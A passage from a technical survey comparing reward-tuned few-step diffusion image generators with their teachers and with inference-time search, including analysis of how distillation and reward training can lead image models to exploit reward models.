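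Shadow Posterior Matching, the method of Xiu and Li, addresses the last sampling step. If a reward has no gradient, GRPO can't improve that step because its output is fixed once its input is given. Xiu and Li get around this by adding fresh noise to a finished image $x$, which gives a possible input $y$ for any of the four steps. Many finished images could have produced the same $y$, and the fake-score network predicts their average. If $x$ scored well, training moves the step's output in the direction from the average towards $x$. If $x$ scored badly, training moves it the other way. The justification is the identity

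$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,(x - \bar x) \mid y\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(x \mid y)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(x) \mid y\big]$$

where $\bar x$ is the average image given $y$. The left side needs only reward values, yet it recovers an average of the reward's gradient. The identity holds if the reward is linear, or if it is smooth and the possible images follow a Gaussian distribution. An object counter is neither linear nor smooth, so for the rewards that most need this method, the identity is only a rough guide.

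Two more terms keep the student close to the teacher and make the artificial inputs resemble those that occur during sampling. Xiu and Li report that four-step generators trained with GenEval or text accuracy as the only reward score higher than earlier few-step methods on both the task reward and ImageReward.

### Where students beat their teachers

The students in this table take four network evaluations per image. The guided teachers take 80 to 100, and FLUX.2 4B takes 50 steps. Each cell gives the teacher's score and then the student's.

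| Method | Model | Trained reward | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDM-R1 | SD3.5-M | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 1.11 | 5.39 → 5.42 |
| TDM-R1 | SD3.5-M | Text accuracy | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 1.09 | 5.39 → 5.45 |
| TDM-R1 | Z-Image | HPSv3 | 0.66 → 0.77 | 0.62 → 0.94 | 5.35 → 5.49 |
| DualHeads | SD3.5-M | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.90 | – | – |
| GDMD | SDXL | CLIPScore, HPSv2 | – | 0.73 → 0.92 | 5.83 → 5.81 |
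| GDMD | SD3-M | CLIPScore, HPSv2 | – | 1.08 → 1.27 | 5.57 → 5.87 |
| RTDMD | SD3-M | CLIPScore, HPSv2 | – | 1.08 → 1.30 | 5.57 → 5.96 |
| RTDMD | FLUX.2 4B | CLIPScore, HPSv2, PickScore, GenEval | 0.76 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 1.37 | 5.33 → 5.77 |

The students score higher in every comparison except GDMD's aesthetic score on SDXL. ImageReward and the aesthetic score are held out in every row. GenEval is held out only in rows that don't list it as a trained reward.

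Some of these gains come from distillation alone. Before any reward training, the TDM student of SD3.5-M had an ImageReward of 0.99, halfway between the teacher's 0.87 and the final 1.11. On SD3-M, DMD2 scored 1.17 without a preference reward, also above its teacher. Reverse KL may help explain this, because it favors students that concentrate on the teacher's most typical images, which can raise the average score but reduce coverage. Adversarial training on real images probably helped DMD2 as well. Measuring what the reward adds requires comparing the same student before and after reward training.

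The effect of the reward is clearer on GenEval, where the TDM student started at 0.61, slightly below its teacher, and reward training raised it to 0.92. Accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.93 for placing objects and from 0.49 to 0.88 for counting them. Two reinforcement learning methods applied to the multi-step model reached GenEval scores of 0.95 and 0.97, so the four-step student comes close with one-twentieth of the evaluations. When the reward was text accuracy, the student's score on it rose from 0.55 to 0.95, compared with 0.59 for the teacher and 0.92 for DualHeads.

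But the same checker supplied both the reward and the GenEval score, so a rise in GenEval may overstate the improvement in following prompts. GenEval2, a newer version of the benchmark, can partly test for this. RTDMD raised FLUX.2 4B's GenEval score by 0.14 but its GenEval2 score by only 0.06, from 0.22 to 0.28. In the same evaluation, Z-Image with TDM-R1, trained only on HPSv3, gained 0.12 on GenEval and 0.11 on GenEval2. The base models differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, but it does suggest that training on the GenEval checker improves some things that only GenEval measures.

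Huang and colleagues report that their four-step FLUX.2 4B beats the larger 50-step FLUX.2 9B on most metrics. It scores higher on all four trained rewards and on ImageReward, HPSv3 and the aesthetic score. It scores lower on GenEval2 (0.28 against 0.36) and text accuracy (0.69 against 0.74), the two held-out tests of whether the image contains what the prompt asked for.

The students' advantage over their teachers is smaller in human judgements than in reward-model scores. In Dong and colleagues' user study, people preferred GDMD's images to the teacher's 55 percent of the time for image quality and 57 percent for following the prompt.

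The gains also require a lot of sampling during training. RTDMD's reward phase on SD3-M ran for 1,000 iterations, each with 48 groups of 24 images, for a total of about 1.15 million images.

### Distill first, reward first, or both at once

It is easiest to train the teacher on the reward first and then distill it, because each stage can use existing methods. Luo and colleagues tested this by using TDM to distill a diffusion model that had already been improved with reinforcement learning. The student's score rose quickly but soon levelled off, and TDM-R1 overtook it. They explain that the teacher limits how much such a student can improve.

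This explanation is incomplete. The reinforcement-learning method they used, DGPO, reaches 0.97 on GenEval and 0.96 on text accuracy with 80 evaluations, and TDM-R1 reaches 0.92 and 0.95. The teacher's score was therefore probably not the limit. Distillation more likely lost something that a student might recover by training on the reward directly.

Another of their tests supports this reading. They froze the reward model implicit in the DGPO-trained network and used it to train the student. The score rose more slowly and ended lower than with a substitute reward model that kept learning from the student's current images. A frozen reward model hasn't learned to judge the mistakes a four-step student makes.

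Jacq and colleagues argue against doing both at once from the start. The teacher learned to denoise ordinary images. As the reward moves the student towards unusual ones, the teacher's predictions on them become less reliable, and the distillation signal gets worse. Their method, rewarded moment matching distillation (RMMD), therefore has two phases. They first distill the teacher into an eight-step student with no reward, then freeze a copy as a reference and fine-tune the student as follows:

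1. Generate an image with the current student and add noise to it.
2. Remove the noise in a single step and compute the reward's gradient on the result.
3. Penalize differences between the average clean images that the student and the frozen reference predict from noisy inputs, and between their individual predictions.

On 64-pixel ImageNet images, the first phase gave an FID of 1.26, close to the teacher's 1.19. Jacq and colleagues then fine-tuned with simple rewards such as smoothness, lack of colour, Inception Score and similarity to the word "red". When they varied the strength of the reward, RMMD reached better combinations of reward and FID than Diff-Instruct++, DRaFT and HyperNoise. Jacq and colleagues think HyperNoise did worse because it changes only the starting noise, which mostly affects broad features of an image.

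These experiments don't isolate the effect of the order of operations. The Diff-Instruct++ baseline also started from a distilled model, and it used one sampling step while RMMD used eight. A direct test would train the same eight-step student on the same reward, with and without a separate distillation phase.

Jacq and colleagues also applied RMMD to GenCast, a diffusion model that forecasts the weather. The reward measured how well the forecasts matched recorded weather, instead of relying on a model of human taste, so a student that beats its teacher is better at the task itself. The student ran 7.5 times as fast as its teacher and was more accurate on 93 percent of the weather variables.

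Among the image methods, GDMD is the main argument for combining distillation and the reward from the start, since scoring the update makes a separate first phase unnecessary. RTDMD distills for 1,500 iterations before adding the reward and scores higher on SD3-M, but the two methods differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about the order. TDM-R1 also starts from a finished few-step student, and both TDM-R1 and RTDMD keep the distillation loss during reward training.

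Papers disagree about which model the student should be kept close to during that later training. RMMD can use the frozen distilled model, which avoids relying on the original teacher once the student has moved away from it. The teacher's predictions may be unreliable on heavily optimized images. Xiu and Li insist on the original teacher because a distilled copy has already lost some of the teacher's variety and can't restore it when used as the reference. They also cite earlier work in which staying close to such a copy did not prevent students from exploiting the reward. Training one student with each reference, at the same reward and penalty strength, would show which problem is worse.

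## Direct comparisons between distilled models and live search

A student that beats its teacher may still score lower than live search on the same generator. The retained gain is the student's improvement over the base model as a share of live search's improvement. To calculate it, researchers need scores for plain sampling, live search and the student, all on the same base model.

The fraction of search's gain that a student retains is easy to misread. If search improves a score by only 0.05, an error of 0.01 in the student's score shifts the fraction by 20 percentage points. The fraction also depends on the search budget. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 4 candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. A student that retains the whole gain from best-of-4 therefore retains only 46 percent of the gain from best-of-50.

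### HyperNoise against best-of-n and ReNO

Eyring and colleagues made the most direct comparison on images. They compared HyperNoise, a student that corrects the starting noise once, with best-of-50 sampling and with ReNO, which generates 50 images while it optimizes the noise. All three methods use the same mixture of four reward models, with GenEval as a held-out metric.

| Generator | Base | HyperNoise | Best-of-50 | ReNO | Retained from best-of-50 | Retained from ReNO |
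|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) | 73% | 57% |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) | 56% | 45% |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | – | 0.76 (40 s) | – | 50% |

The student keeps about half of ReNO's gain on all three generators and somewhat more of the gain from best-of-50. These percentages are rough because the scores have only two decimals. Rounding alone means that SANA-Sprint's 56 percent could be anything from 44 to 67 percent, and FLUX-schnell's 50 percent anything from 38 to 63. (The paper's text gives the FLUX-schnell student 0.71 instead of 0.72, but its six skill scores average 0.718.)

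HyperNoise is 33 to 50 times as fast as best-of-50, but best-of-50 gives better results. A fairer comparison is with a smaller search that reaches the same score. If rewards are normally distributed and GenEval rises in proportion to the reward of the selected image, the SANA-Sprint student matches best-of-6 and the SD-Turbo student matches best-of-12. At the speeds in the table, those searches would take about 1.8 and 2.4 seconds, so the students are 6 to 8 times as fast at the same score. GenEval gains probably level off as $n$ grows, in which case even fewer candidates would match the students.

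ReNO takes twice as long as best-of-50, so the equal-time comparison is with best-of-100. By the same estimate, best-of-100 would score about 0.61 on SD-Turbo and 0.80 on SANA-Sprint, narrowing the gap with ReNO to 0.01 or 0.02.

At equal compute, the baseline for SANA-Sprint is the two-step model's score of 0.72, and the gain HyperNoise retains falls to 43 percent of best-of-50's and 33 percent of ReNO's. The advantage at equal compute almost disappears on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. There, the one-step model with HyperNoise scores 79.20 and the plain two-step model scores 79.07. Eyring and colleagues note that their reward models read fewer than 77 tokens of a prompt and so offer little help with long prompts. A live search using those reward models would have the same limitation.

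The rank of HyperNoise's LoRA matrices limits how complicated a correction they can make, and therefore how much the student can learn. On SANA-Sprint, rank 8 gave no improvement over the base model's 0.70, rank 16 reached 0.71, and ranks 64 and 128 both reached 0.75. Since doubling the rank from 64 to 128 didn't help, the rest of the gap to live search must have another cause, such as the difficulty of applying one learned rule to unfamiliar prompts.

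### Which improvements survive

GenEval's six skill scores show where the student falls short. All three generators score 0.99 or 1.00 on drawing a single object, so they have almost no room to improve. For the other five skills, each table cell gives the scores of the base model, HyperNoise and ReNO, with the retained gain in brackets. Attribution means giving each of two objects the right colour.

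| Skill | SD-Turbo | SANA-Sprint | FLUX-schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.51, 0.65, 0.84 (42%) | 0.80, 0.88, 0.93 (62%) | 0.88, 0.93, 0.94 (83%) |
| Counting | 0.38, 0.50, 0.60 (55%) | 0.64, 0.71, 0.74 (70%) | 0.66, 0.67, 0.70 (25%) |
| Colour | 0.85, 0.89, 0.90 (80%) | 0.86, 0.85, 0.92 (−17%) | 0.78, 0.83, 0.86 (63%) |
| Position | 0.07, 0.14, 0.11 (175%) | 0.41, 0.51, 0.60 (53%) | 0.27, 0.30, 0.39 (25%) |
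| Attribution | 0.14, 0.22, 0.36 (36%) | 0.51, 0.55, 0.67 (25%) | 0.48, 0.59, 0.65 (65%) |

The student's clearest weakness on the two smaller generators is attribution. Live search improves attribution scores by 0.22 and 0.16, and the student keeps about a third of the gain on one generator and a quarter on the other. A search can check whether an image has a red cup and a blue plate, while the student has to choose the noise without seeing the resulting image. But FLUX-schnell's student keeps 65 percent of the attribution gain and does worse on counting and position, so attribution isn't always the hardest skill to distill.

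The extreme percentages come from small denominators. ReNO improves SD-Turbo's position score by only 0.04, so a student that gains 0.07 appears to retain 175 percent of that gain. GenEval has 553 prompts, or about 92 per skill, and Eyring and colleagues generated four images for each prompt. Even if the images were independent, a skill score near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.026. Many differences in the table are not much larger than that.

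The possible gain also depends on what the search can change. Eyring and colleagues tested a third method, in which a language model rewrites the prompt in ten rounds of five proposals. On SANA-Sprint, it took 95 seconds per image and matched HyperNoise's overall score of 0.75. Its counting score of 0.82 was higher than ReNO's 0.74, but its position score of 0.36 was lower than the base model's 0.41. A student that learned from both prompt rewriting and noise search might therefore improve more than one that learned from either alone.

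### Students that outscore the search

VIDD and DAV, which train the generator itself over many rounds, often score higher than live search on the base model. Su and colleagues compared VIDD with best-of-n on proteins, DNA and small molecules. Lee and colleagues compared DAV with DAS, a particle-based search, on the aesthetic scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. The last column gives the score from running a search on the trained student.

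| Student and score | Base | Live search on base | Student | Retained gain | Search on student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDD, β-sheet share | 0.05 | 0.26 (best-of-32) | 0.83 | 370% | 0.84 |
| VIDD, DNA activity | 0.14 | 1.30 (best-of-32) | 8.28 | 700% | 8.40 |
| VIDD, PD-L1 binding (ipTM) | 0.15 | 0.27 (best-of-128) | 0.82 | 560% | 0.84 |
| VIDD, IFNAR2 binding (ipTM) | 0.12 | 0.25 (best-of-128) | 0.51 | 300% | 0.66 |
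| VIDD, docking | 7.2 | 10.2 (best-of-32) | 9.4 | 73% | 12.1 |
| DAV, aesthetic score | 5.40 | 7.22 (DAS) | 8.04 | 145% | 9.18 |
| DAV-KL, aesthetic score | 5.40 | 7.22 (DAS) | 6.99 | 87% | 8.66 |

VIDD refreshed its searcher 400 times during DNA training, so it was not bound by the $n$-fold limit on a single search. Its retained gain of 700 percent therefore doesn't mean that the student learned best-of-32 exceptionally well. Under a bell curve fitted to the base and best-of-32 scores, the student's DNA activity is about 14 standard deviations above the base model's, a level that no practical number of candidates would reach.

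Docking is the only VIDD task on which live search outperforms the distilled model. VIDD refreshed the searcher only 50 times there, fewer than on any other task, so selection had less chance to compound. The base model also produces reasonably good molecules, so searching directly is productive. By the bell-curve estimate, the docking student matches best-of-10. After training, it needs one sample per molecule and no docking runs, so it still uses much less compute than best-of-32.

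VIDD's closest live counterpart is SVDD, not best-of-n, which isn't the search VIDD distills. SVDD uses the same estimate of the final reward to choose each denoising step. Su and colleagues compared VIDD with SVDD and SMC steering on the chemical quality of 512 molecules, but not on docking scores. VIDD's molecules were closer to a test set of real ones, with a Fréchet ChemNet Distance (a chemical counterpart of FID) of 4.9, against 12.3 for SVDD, 22.7 for SMC and 13.0 for the base model. VIDD and SVDD produced no duplicates, but only 41 percent of SMC's molecules were distinct, probably because resampling filled the batch with copies.

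DAV's comparison has a similar mismatch, because DAV learns from its own search but the live baseline is DAS. Measuring retention directly would require running DAV's search on the original model and comparing the results with those of a student trained only on them. When the original model was kept as the searcher, such a student's aesthetic score did not rise, perhaps because it needed more training. The result still suggests that DAV's lead over DAS comes from repeating the search with better models rather than from copying one search efficiently.

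The methods rank differently on ImageReward, which DAV did not train on. The base model scored 0.90, DAS 1.07, DAV 0.95 and DAV-KL 1.13. Plain DAV's gain over the base model was 145 percent of DAS's gain on the trained reward but only 29 percent on ImageReward. DAV-KL's gain was 87 percent of DAS's on the trained reward and 135 percent on ImageReward. Plain DAV's small ImageReward gain is also uncertain, because its score had a standard deviation of 0.21 across three training runs.

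VIDD's lead on DNA extends beyond its training reward. On the held-out accessibility test, the distilled model scored 0.82, while the base model still scored 0.00 even with best-of-32 sampling. Here, searching through more of the base model's samples would probably be a poor substitute for training.

VIDD and DAV also had easier tasks than HyperNoise. Each VIDD student learned one narrow job, such as designing binders for PD-L1, and DAV trained on 40 simple animal prompts. HyperNoise had to improve images for prompts it had never seen, and it could change the noise only once. It kept about half of the gain, which is therefore a better guide to what a general text-to-image student can keep, although the figure comes from one method and one main benchmark.

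### Searching with a trained student

Developers can also run live search on a distilled model. In the docking task, the gains from distillation and search nearly add up, since best-of-32 adds 3.0 points to the base model and 2.7 to the student. The combination reaches 12.1, higher than either method alone. For IFNAR2, best-of-128 adds 0.13 to the base model and 0.15 to the student.

On the other VIDD tasks, search adds very little to the students. The gain from best-of-32 falls from 1.16 to 0.12 on DNA and from 0.21 to 0.01 on β-sheets, and the gain from best-of-128 falls from 0.12 to 0.02 on PD-L1. Best-of-n can only help when some candidates score higher than others, and these students' samples have almost the same rewards. Search on the DNA student also lowered accessibility from 0.82 to 0.75, so the small gain in activity may not be worthwhile.

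For images, DAV's own search raised the trained score by 1.14 points for the plain student and 1.67 for the DAV-KL student. These gains are roughly 63 and 92 percent of the 1.82 points that DAS added to the base model, but the comparison is only approximate because the searches differ. The KL penalty appears to leave more for search to improve. The held-out score, ImageReward, hardly changed, going from 0.95 to 0.91 for DAV and from 1.13 to 1.14 for DAV-KL.

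Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tested several searches on models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Their training method includes a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a noisy image. After training, the critic can steer sampling as well. Its gradient shows how to change the noisy image $x_t$ so that the predicted reward rises, and the sampler adjusts its noise prediction accordingly:

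$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \eta\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t} V(x_t, t, c)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction and $\eta$ sets the strength of the steering. The critic starts as a copy of the diffusion model with a small added network that outputs one number. It works directly on the model's noisy representation. Liang and colleagues argue that this is more reliable than giving a reward model blurry predicted images, which differ from its training images.

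One study compared critic guidance, best-of-n and SMC steering by HPSv2.1 score on models already trained with reinforcement learning on a reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, critic guidance beat best-of-n. On SD3.5-M, best-of-n scored highest of the three, followed by critic guidance and then SMC. Guiding every candidate with the critic and then keeping the best one scored higher than any single method on both models, so search could still improve the models' samples after this training.

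Liang and colleagues emphasize that critic guidance generates one sample, while best-of-$n$ and SMC generate $n$. But each guided step also requires a forward and a backward pass through a critic about the size of the generator. One guided sample therefore takes roughly as much compute as three ordinary ones, so the compute advantage over best-of-$n$ is smaller than a factor of $n$.

The paper's main search comparison doesn't include the models before training, so retained gain can't be calculated from it. A fair base score would also be hard to choose, because the models were trained and tested without classifier-free guidance. Without guidance, SD3.5-M starts at 0.20 on GenEval, and training on that reward raises it to 0.98. With guidance, SD3.5-M scored 0.63 in the TDM-R1 experiments. Measured from that score, the improvement would be 0.35, because ordinary guidance already provides more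 than half of the gain over the unguided model. Any retained gain calculated from the unguided model would therefore mix the benefit of guidance with the benefit of search.

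## Whether distillation makes reward hacking worse

Researchers usually calculate retained gain on the trained reward, which counts an exploit as a success. If a search picks garish images because the reward model scores them too highly, a student that learns to make garish images seems to have retained the whole gain.

Distillation might make reward hacking worse in three ways. The student may inherit exploits that the search already favoured, repeated rounds of search and training may amplify them, and training may find new exploits that a search over the base model could not have reached.

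Suppose one base-model image in 100 is garish, and the reward model scores garish images above all others. Best-of-16 search at inference time returns a garish image 15 percent of the time. A student that perfectly distills this search produces them equally often, so it inherits the exploit without making it worse. A second round of search and distillation raises the rate to 92 percent, because two rounds of best-of-16 equal one round of best-of-256. Selection alone can't produce an image that the base model never makes. Such an image can appear only if the student departs from its training images, or if the training method pushes the weights directly towards a higher reward.

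| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Inheritance | Held-out scores for the search and for its student after one round, at the same trained reward |
| Amplification | Held-out scores after every round, next to the trained reward |
| New exploits | A very large live search on the base model that fails to return the student's bad images |

### Oil paintings from few-step models

In *Flash-DMD*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared images from several reward-tuned versions of SDXL. Hyper-SD, a four-step model trained with ImageReward, made overexposed pictures that looked like oil paintings. PSO (pairwise sample optimization), trained with PickScore, made smoothed pictures with little detail.

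They trace both failures to the steps at which the reward acts. Hyper-SD and PSO apply the reward to clean images, so its gradient reaches only the last, low-noise steps. By then the layout is fixed, and the easiest way to raise the score is to adopt a colour palette or finish that the reward model happens to score highly.

Automatic scores would not have revealed the problem in Hyper-SD. The scores below are for 10,000 COCO captions. MPS is another model of human preference.

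| Model | Evaluations | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 100 | 0.714 | 0.2265 | 0.2865 | 11.87 |
| Hyper-SD | 4 | 1.085 | 0.2324 | 0.3030 | 12.45 |
| PSO | 4 | 0.916 | 0.2338 | 0.2897 | 12.53 |
| LPO | 40 | 1.042 | 0.2342 | 0.2965 | 12.58 |
| Flash-DMD | 4 | 1.004 | 0.2346 | 0.2930 | 12.84 |

Hyper-SD beats the original SDXL on every score. It has the highest HPSv2 and ImageReward scores, so a second reward model also did not penalize the overexposure. But PickScore and MPS rank it last among the four tuned models.

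LPO is evidence against the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues describe its images as oversmoothed, even though it samples with 40 evaluations and comes from the work that supplied Flash-DMD's reward model, which can score noisy images at any step. This kind of failure can therefore occur without few-step sampling, and probably without a reward confined to clean images.

Flash-DMD applies preference training at the two noisiest of its four steps. From one noisy image, it draws four candidates for the next state, and the reward model identifies the best and the worst. The student learns to make the best more likely relative to the worst. These updates alternate with ordinary distillation updates, which pull the student back towards the teacher. Chen and colleagues varied the mix:

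| Reward updates per distillation update | PickScore | HPSv2 | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.2322 | 0.2960 | 12.67 |
| 1 | 0.2330 | 0.2945 | 12.76 |
| 2 | 0.2329 | 0.2942 | 12.77 |
| 5 | 0.2345 | 0.2904 | 12.76 |
| 10 | 0.2344 | 0.2874 | 12.69 |
| Reward updates only | 0.2345 | 0.2882 | 12.69 |

As the share of reward updates grows, PickScore rises and HPSv2 falls. At ten reward updates per distillation update, the scores are about the same as without distillation. Continued distillation therefore seems to limit reward hacking, but HPSv2 still falls below its starting value in every version.

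The evidence about when to apply the reward is mixed. Compared with rewarding every noise level, rewarding only the high-noise steps gave better ImageReward and PickScore but worse CLIPScore, HPSv2 and MPS. Chen and colleagues call the restricted version better. Their main ablation doesn't include a run with the reward at the low-noise steps only, which would test the diagnosis directly.

### Exploiting a reward for imitation

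Reward hacking can occur without a model of human taste. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) rewards a student only for copying its teacher. It distills an ImageNet model from 256 steps to eight and Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 50 steps to five. Teacher and student start from the same noise, and frozen encoders such as CLIP turn each finished image into a list of numbers. The reward is the similarity between the two lists, and the student is trained with reinforcement learning to increase it.

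The reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off, and longer training produced artefacts, even though a perfect copy would get the highest possible reward with this target. Tighkhorshid and colleagues therefore used held-out FID to decide how long to train.

The exploit is possible because an encoder discards most of the image. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the output of an encoder $f$ is approximately

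$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. Any change with $J\delta = 0$ leaves the reward almost unchanged. A 64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. If an encoder outputs 1,000, at least 11,288 independent directions of change have no first-order effect on the reward. With four such encoders, at least 8,288 remain. The student can drift in those directions without any penalty.

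This fits the modest benefit of adding encoders. Going from CLIP alone to four encoders improved FID from 27.4 to 26.4 on COCO and from 18.8 to 18.6 on ImageNet, though the ImageNet difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Tighkhorshid and colleagues consider using several encoders a partial remedy.

They also report that hacking appears earlier and is harder to detect at larger scales and resolutions, where training converges faster. Comparing their two main settings, ImageNet and COCO, doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because only the ImageNet runs had a KL penalty towards the teacher.

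Reinforcement learning gave a better FID than backpropagating the same reward in all four comparisons, such as 26.4 against 29.6 on COCO with four encoders. Backpropagation follows the reward's gradient, which points toward a higher score whether or not the picture improves. Reinforcement learning uses only the scores of images the student has sampled, which may make narrow exploits harder to find. But the backpropagation runs also used a deterministic sampler and a truncated gradient, and either could have affected the result.

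ReDiF supports the general point that more optimization eventually leads to more reward hacking. It does not show whether the artefacts were flaws in the starting model that were amplified or new flaws.

### Losing the prompt

A model that hacks its reward can stop following its prompts, generate less varied images, or do both. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, call these failures semantic collapse and diversity collapse. They detect semantic collapse with ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, and diversity collapse with distances between images. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with DRaFT, the images became abstract textures with similar backgrounds. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so the model could ignore the prompt without lowering its score.

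One experiment shows why the two need separate tests. Each method could query the aesthetic score only a limited number of times. SEIKO and SQDF (Kang and colleagues' method) learned a substitute reward from those queries, while PPO used the scores directly. All three had a KL penalty. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance, where higher values mean more varied images.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward (held out) | Diversity |
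|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

PPO's images were nearly as varied as SQDF's but matched their prompts far less well, although PPO's ImageReward varied widely between runs. Measuring diversity alone would not have revealed this failure. SEIKO and SQDF ended with almost the same aesthetic score, but their ImageReward differed by 2.8 points, so models with similar scores on the trained reward can differ in how badly they hack it.

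SQDF is named after the soft Q-function, which gives the reward to expect after a particular denoising step, minus the cost of moving away from the base model in later steps. Kang and colleagues approximate it by predicting the clean image with a consistency model $f$ and scoring the prediction. The loss at step $t$ is

$$-\gamma^{\,t-1}\, r\big(f(x_{t-1})\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)$$

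With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the reward at the first, noisiest step is weighted 0.6 percent as much as at the last, while the KL penalty stays at full strength. This keeps the early steps, which establish what the picture shows, close to the base model. Setting $\gamma = 1$ raised the final aesthetic score but sharply lowered prompt alignment and diversity.

In Flash-DMD, Chen and colleagues blame rewards that act late in sampling, but Kang and colleagues got less hacking by concentrating the reward there. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, instead blame the common practice of applying the same final reward to every step, which they say encourages shortcuts. Their method uses the preference reward only in the middle of sampling. Early steps get a reward for moving away from the starting noise, and late steps get an objective that favours stable convergence.

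All three methods reportedly reduce reward hacking, although each withholds the reward from different steps. They also differ in their penalties, reward models and numbers of sampling steps. The timing of the reward may matter, but these experiments don't establish which steps lead to hacking when rewarded.

### Controlling drift in Centered Reward Distillation

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, offer evidence that putting a reward into the weights need not ruin the model. Their method, CRD, distills the reward itself without imitating a search. It aims at the reward-tilted distribution, which implies that for each prompt

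$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

where $p^*$ is the target and $p_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model. The constant $Z$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every image of a given prompt. CRD generates a group of images for the prompt and subtracts the group's average from both sides, which removes $Z$. Training then makes the two centred sides match.

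The network can't compute these probabilities exactly, so CRD compares how well the current and reference models denoise each image. If the current model makes a smaller error, the method treats the image as having become more likely.

The reference has to follow the model during training, because comparisons with a distant reference become noisy. But a moving reference compounds the tilt each round, as repeated exponential weighting does. Zhu and colleagues add three controls.

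CRD keeps two lagged copies of the model. One follows the current model closely and generates the training images, while the other follows more slowly and serves as the reference. If a single copy did both jobs and caught up with the current model, the probability ratio would approach one and the training signal would disappear. With a fast-moving reference, the reward for legible text rose sooner, but the distance from the base model became unstable and the images collapsed to plain words on flat backgrounds.

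CRD's model samples without classifier-free guidance, but its penalty measures the distance to the base model's guided prediction, at a guidance scale of 4.5. A penalty based on the unguided prediction would pull the model towards poor images. Training on CRD's penalty alone would amount to guidance distillation.

The anchor also limits amplification. Suppose that training is perfect, and that each round carries a KL penalty of strength $\beta_{\text{old}}$ towards the previous model and $\beta_{\text{init}}$ towards a fixed base model. If the model after $k$ rounds is the base model tilted by $\exp(\lambda_k r)$, the next round gives

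$$\lambda_{k+1} = \frac{1 + \beta_{\text{old}}\,\lambda_k}{\beta_{\text{old}} + \beta_{\text{init}}}$$

With $\beta_{\text{old}} = 1$ and no anchor, $\lambda$ grows by 1 every round, reaching 20 after 20 rounds. With an anchor of $\beta_{\text{init}} = 0.1$, $\lambda$ reaches 6.1 after ten rounds and 8.5 after 20, and never exceeds $1/\beta_{\text{init}} = 10$. CRD only approximates these penalties and rescales the rewards within each group, so its actual limit will differ.

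CRD multiplies the strength of its anchor penalty by the image's reward, scaled from 0 to 1. An image that fails the task gets no penalty and can change freely, while one that fully succeeds gets the full penalty. The penalty is therefore never stronger than a constant one at the same setting. Its main benefit is speed, which makes a strong anchor practical. Zhu and colleagues report faster learning with little loss of quality. Adding the reward-dependent penalty to DiffusionNFT also reduced the blank backgrounds in its images.

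SD3.5-M was trained separately on GenEval and on text accuracy, then evaluated on DrawBench prompts using preference scores that were not part of training. AWM, Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT are reinforcement-learning baselines.

| Method | GenEval (trained) | ImageReward | PickScore | Text accuracy (trained) | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided base model | 0.63 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
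| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| AWM, no guidance | 0.91 | 0.39 | 21.76 | 0.97 | −0.64 | 20.82 |
| AWM, guidance | 0.86 | 1.06 | 22.12 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 22.36 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| CRD | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

CRD raises GenEval from 0.63 to 0.93 while improving both unseen scores. On text accuracy, it keeps ImageReward at the base model's level. The unanchored methods do much worse on the unseen scores.

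The cleanest comparison is between the two Flow-GRPO rows. Both reach 0.95 on GenEval, but ImageReward falls to 0.44 without a KL penalty and rises to 1.03 with one. An ordinary KL penalty therefore does about as well as CRD's three controls. CRD's main advantage over Flow-GRPO is that it trains faster.

Guidance explains some of the remaining differences. Adding guidance to AWM trained on text accuracy raises its ImageReward from −0.64 to 0.96, with almost no change in accuracy. An unguided model starts with poor preference scores, so DiffusionNFT's −0.81 doesn't measure hacking alone. CRD's anchor distills guidance into its model, which raises the same scores that Zhu and colleagues use to detect hacking.

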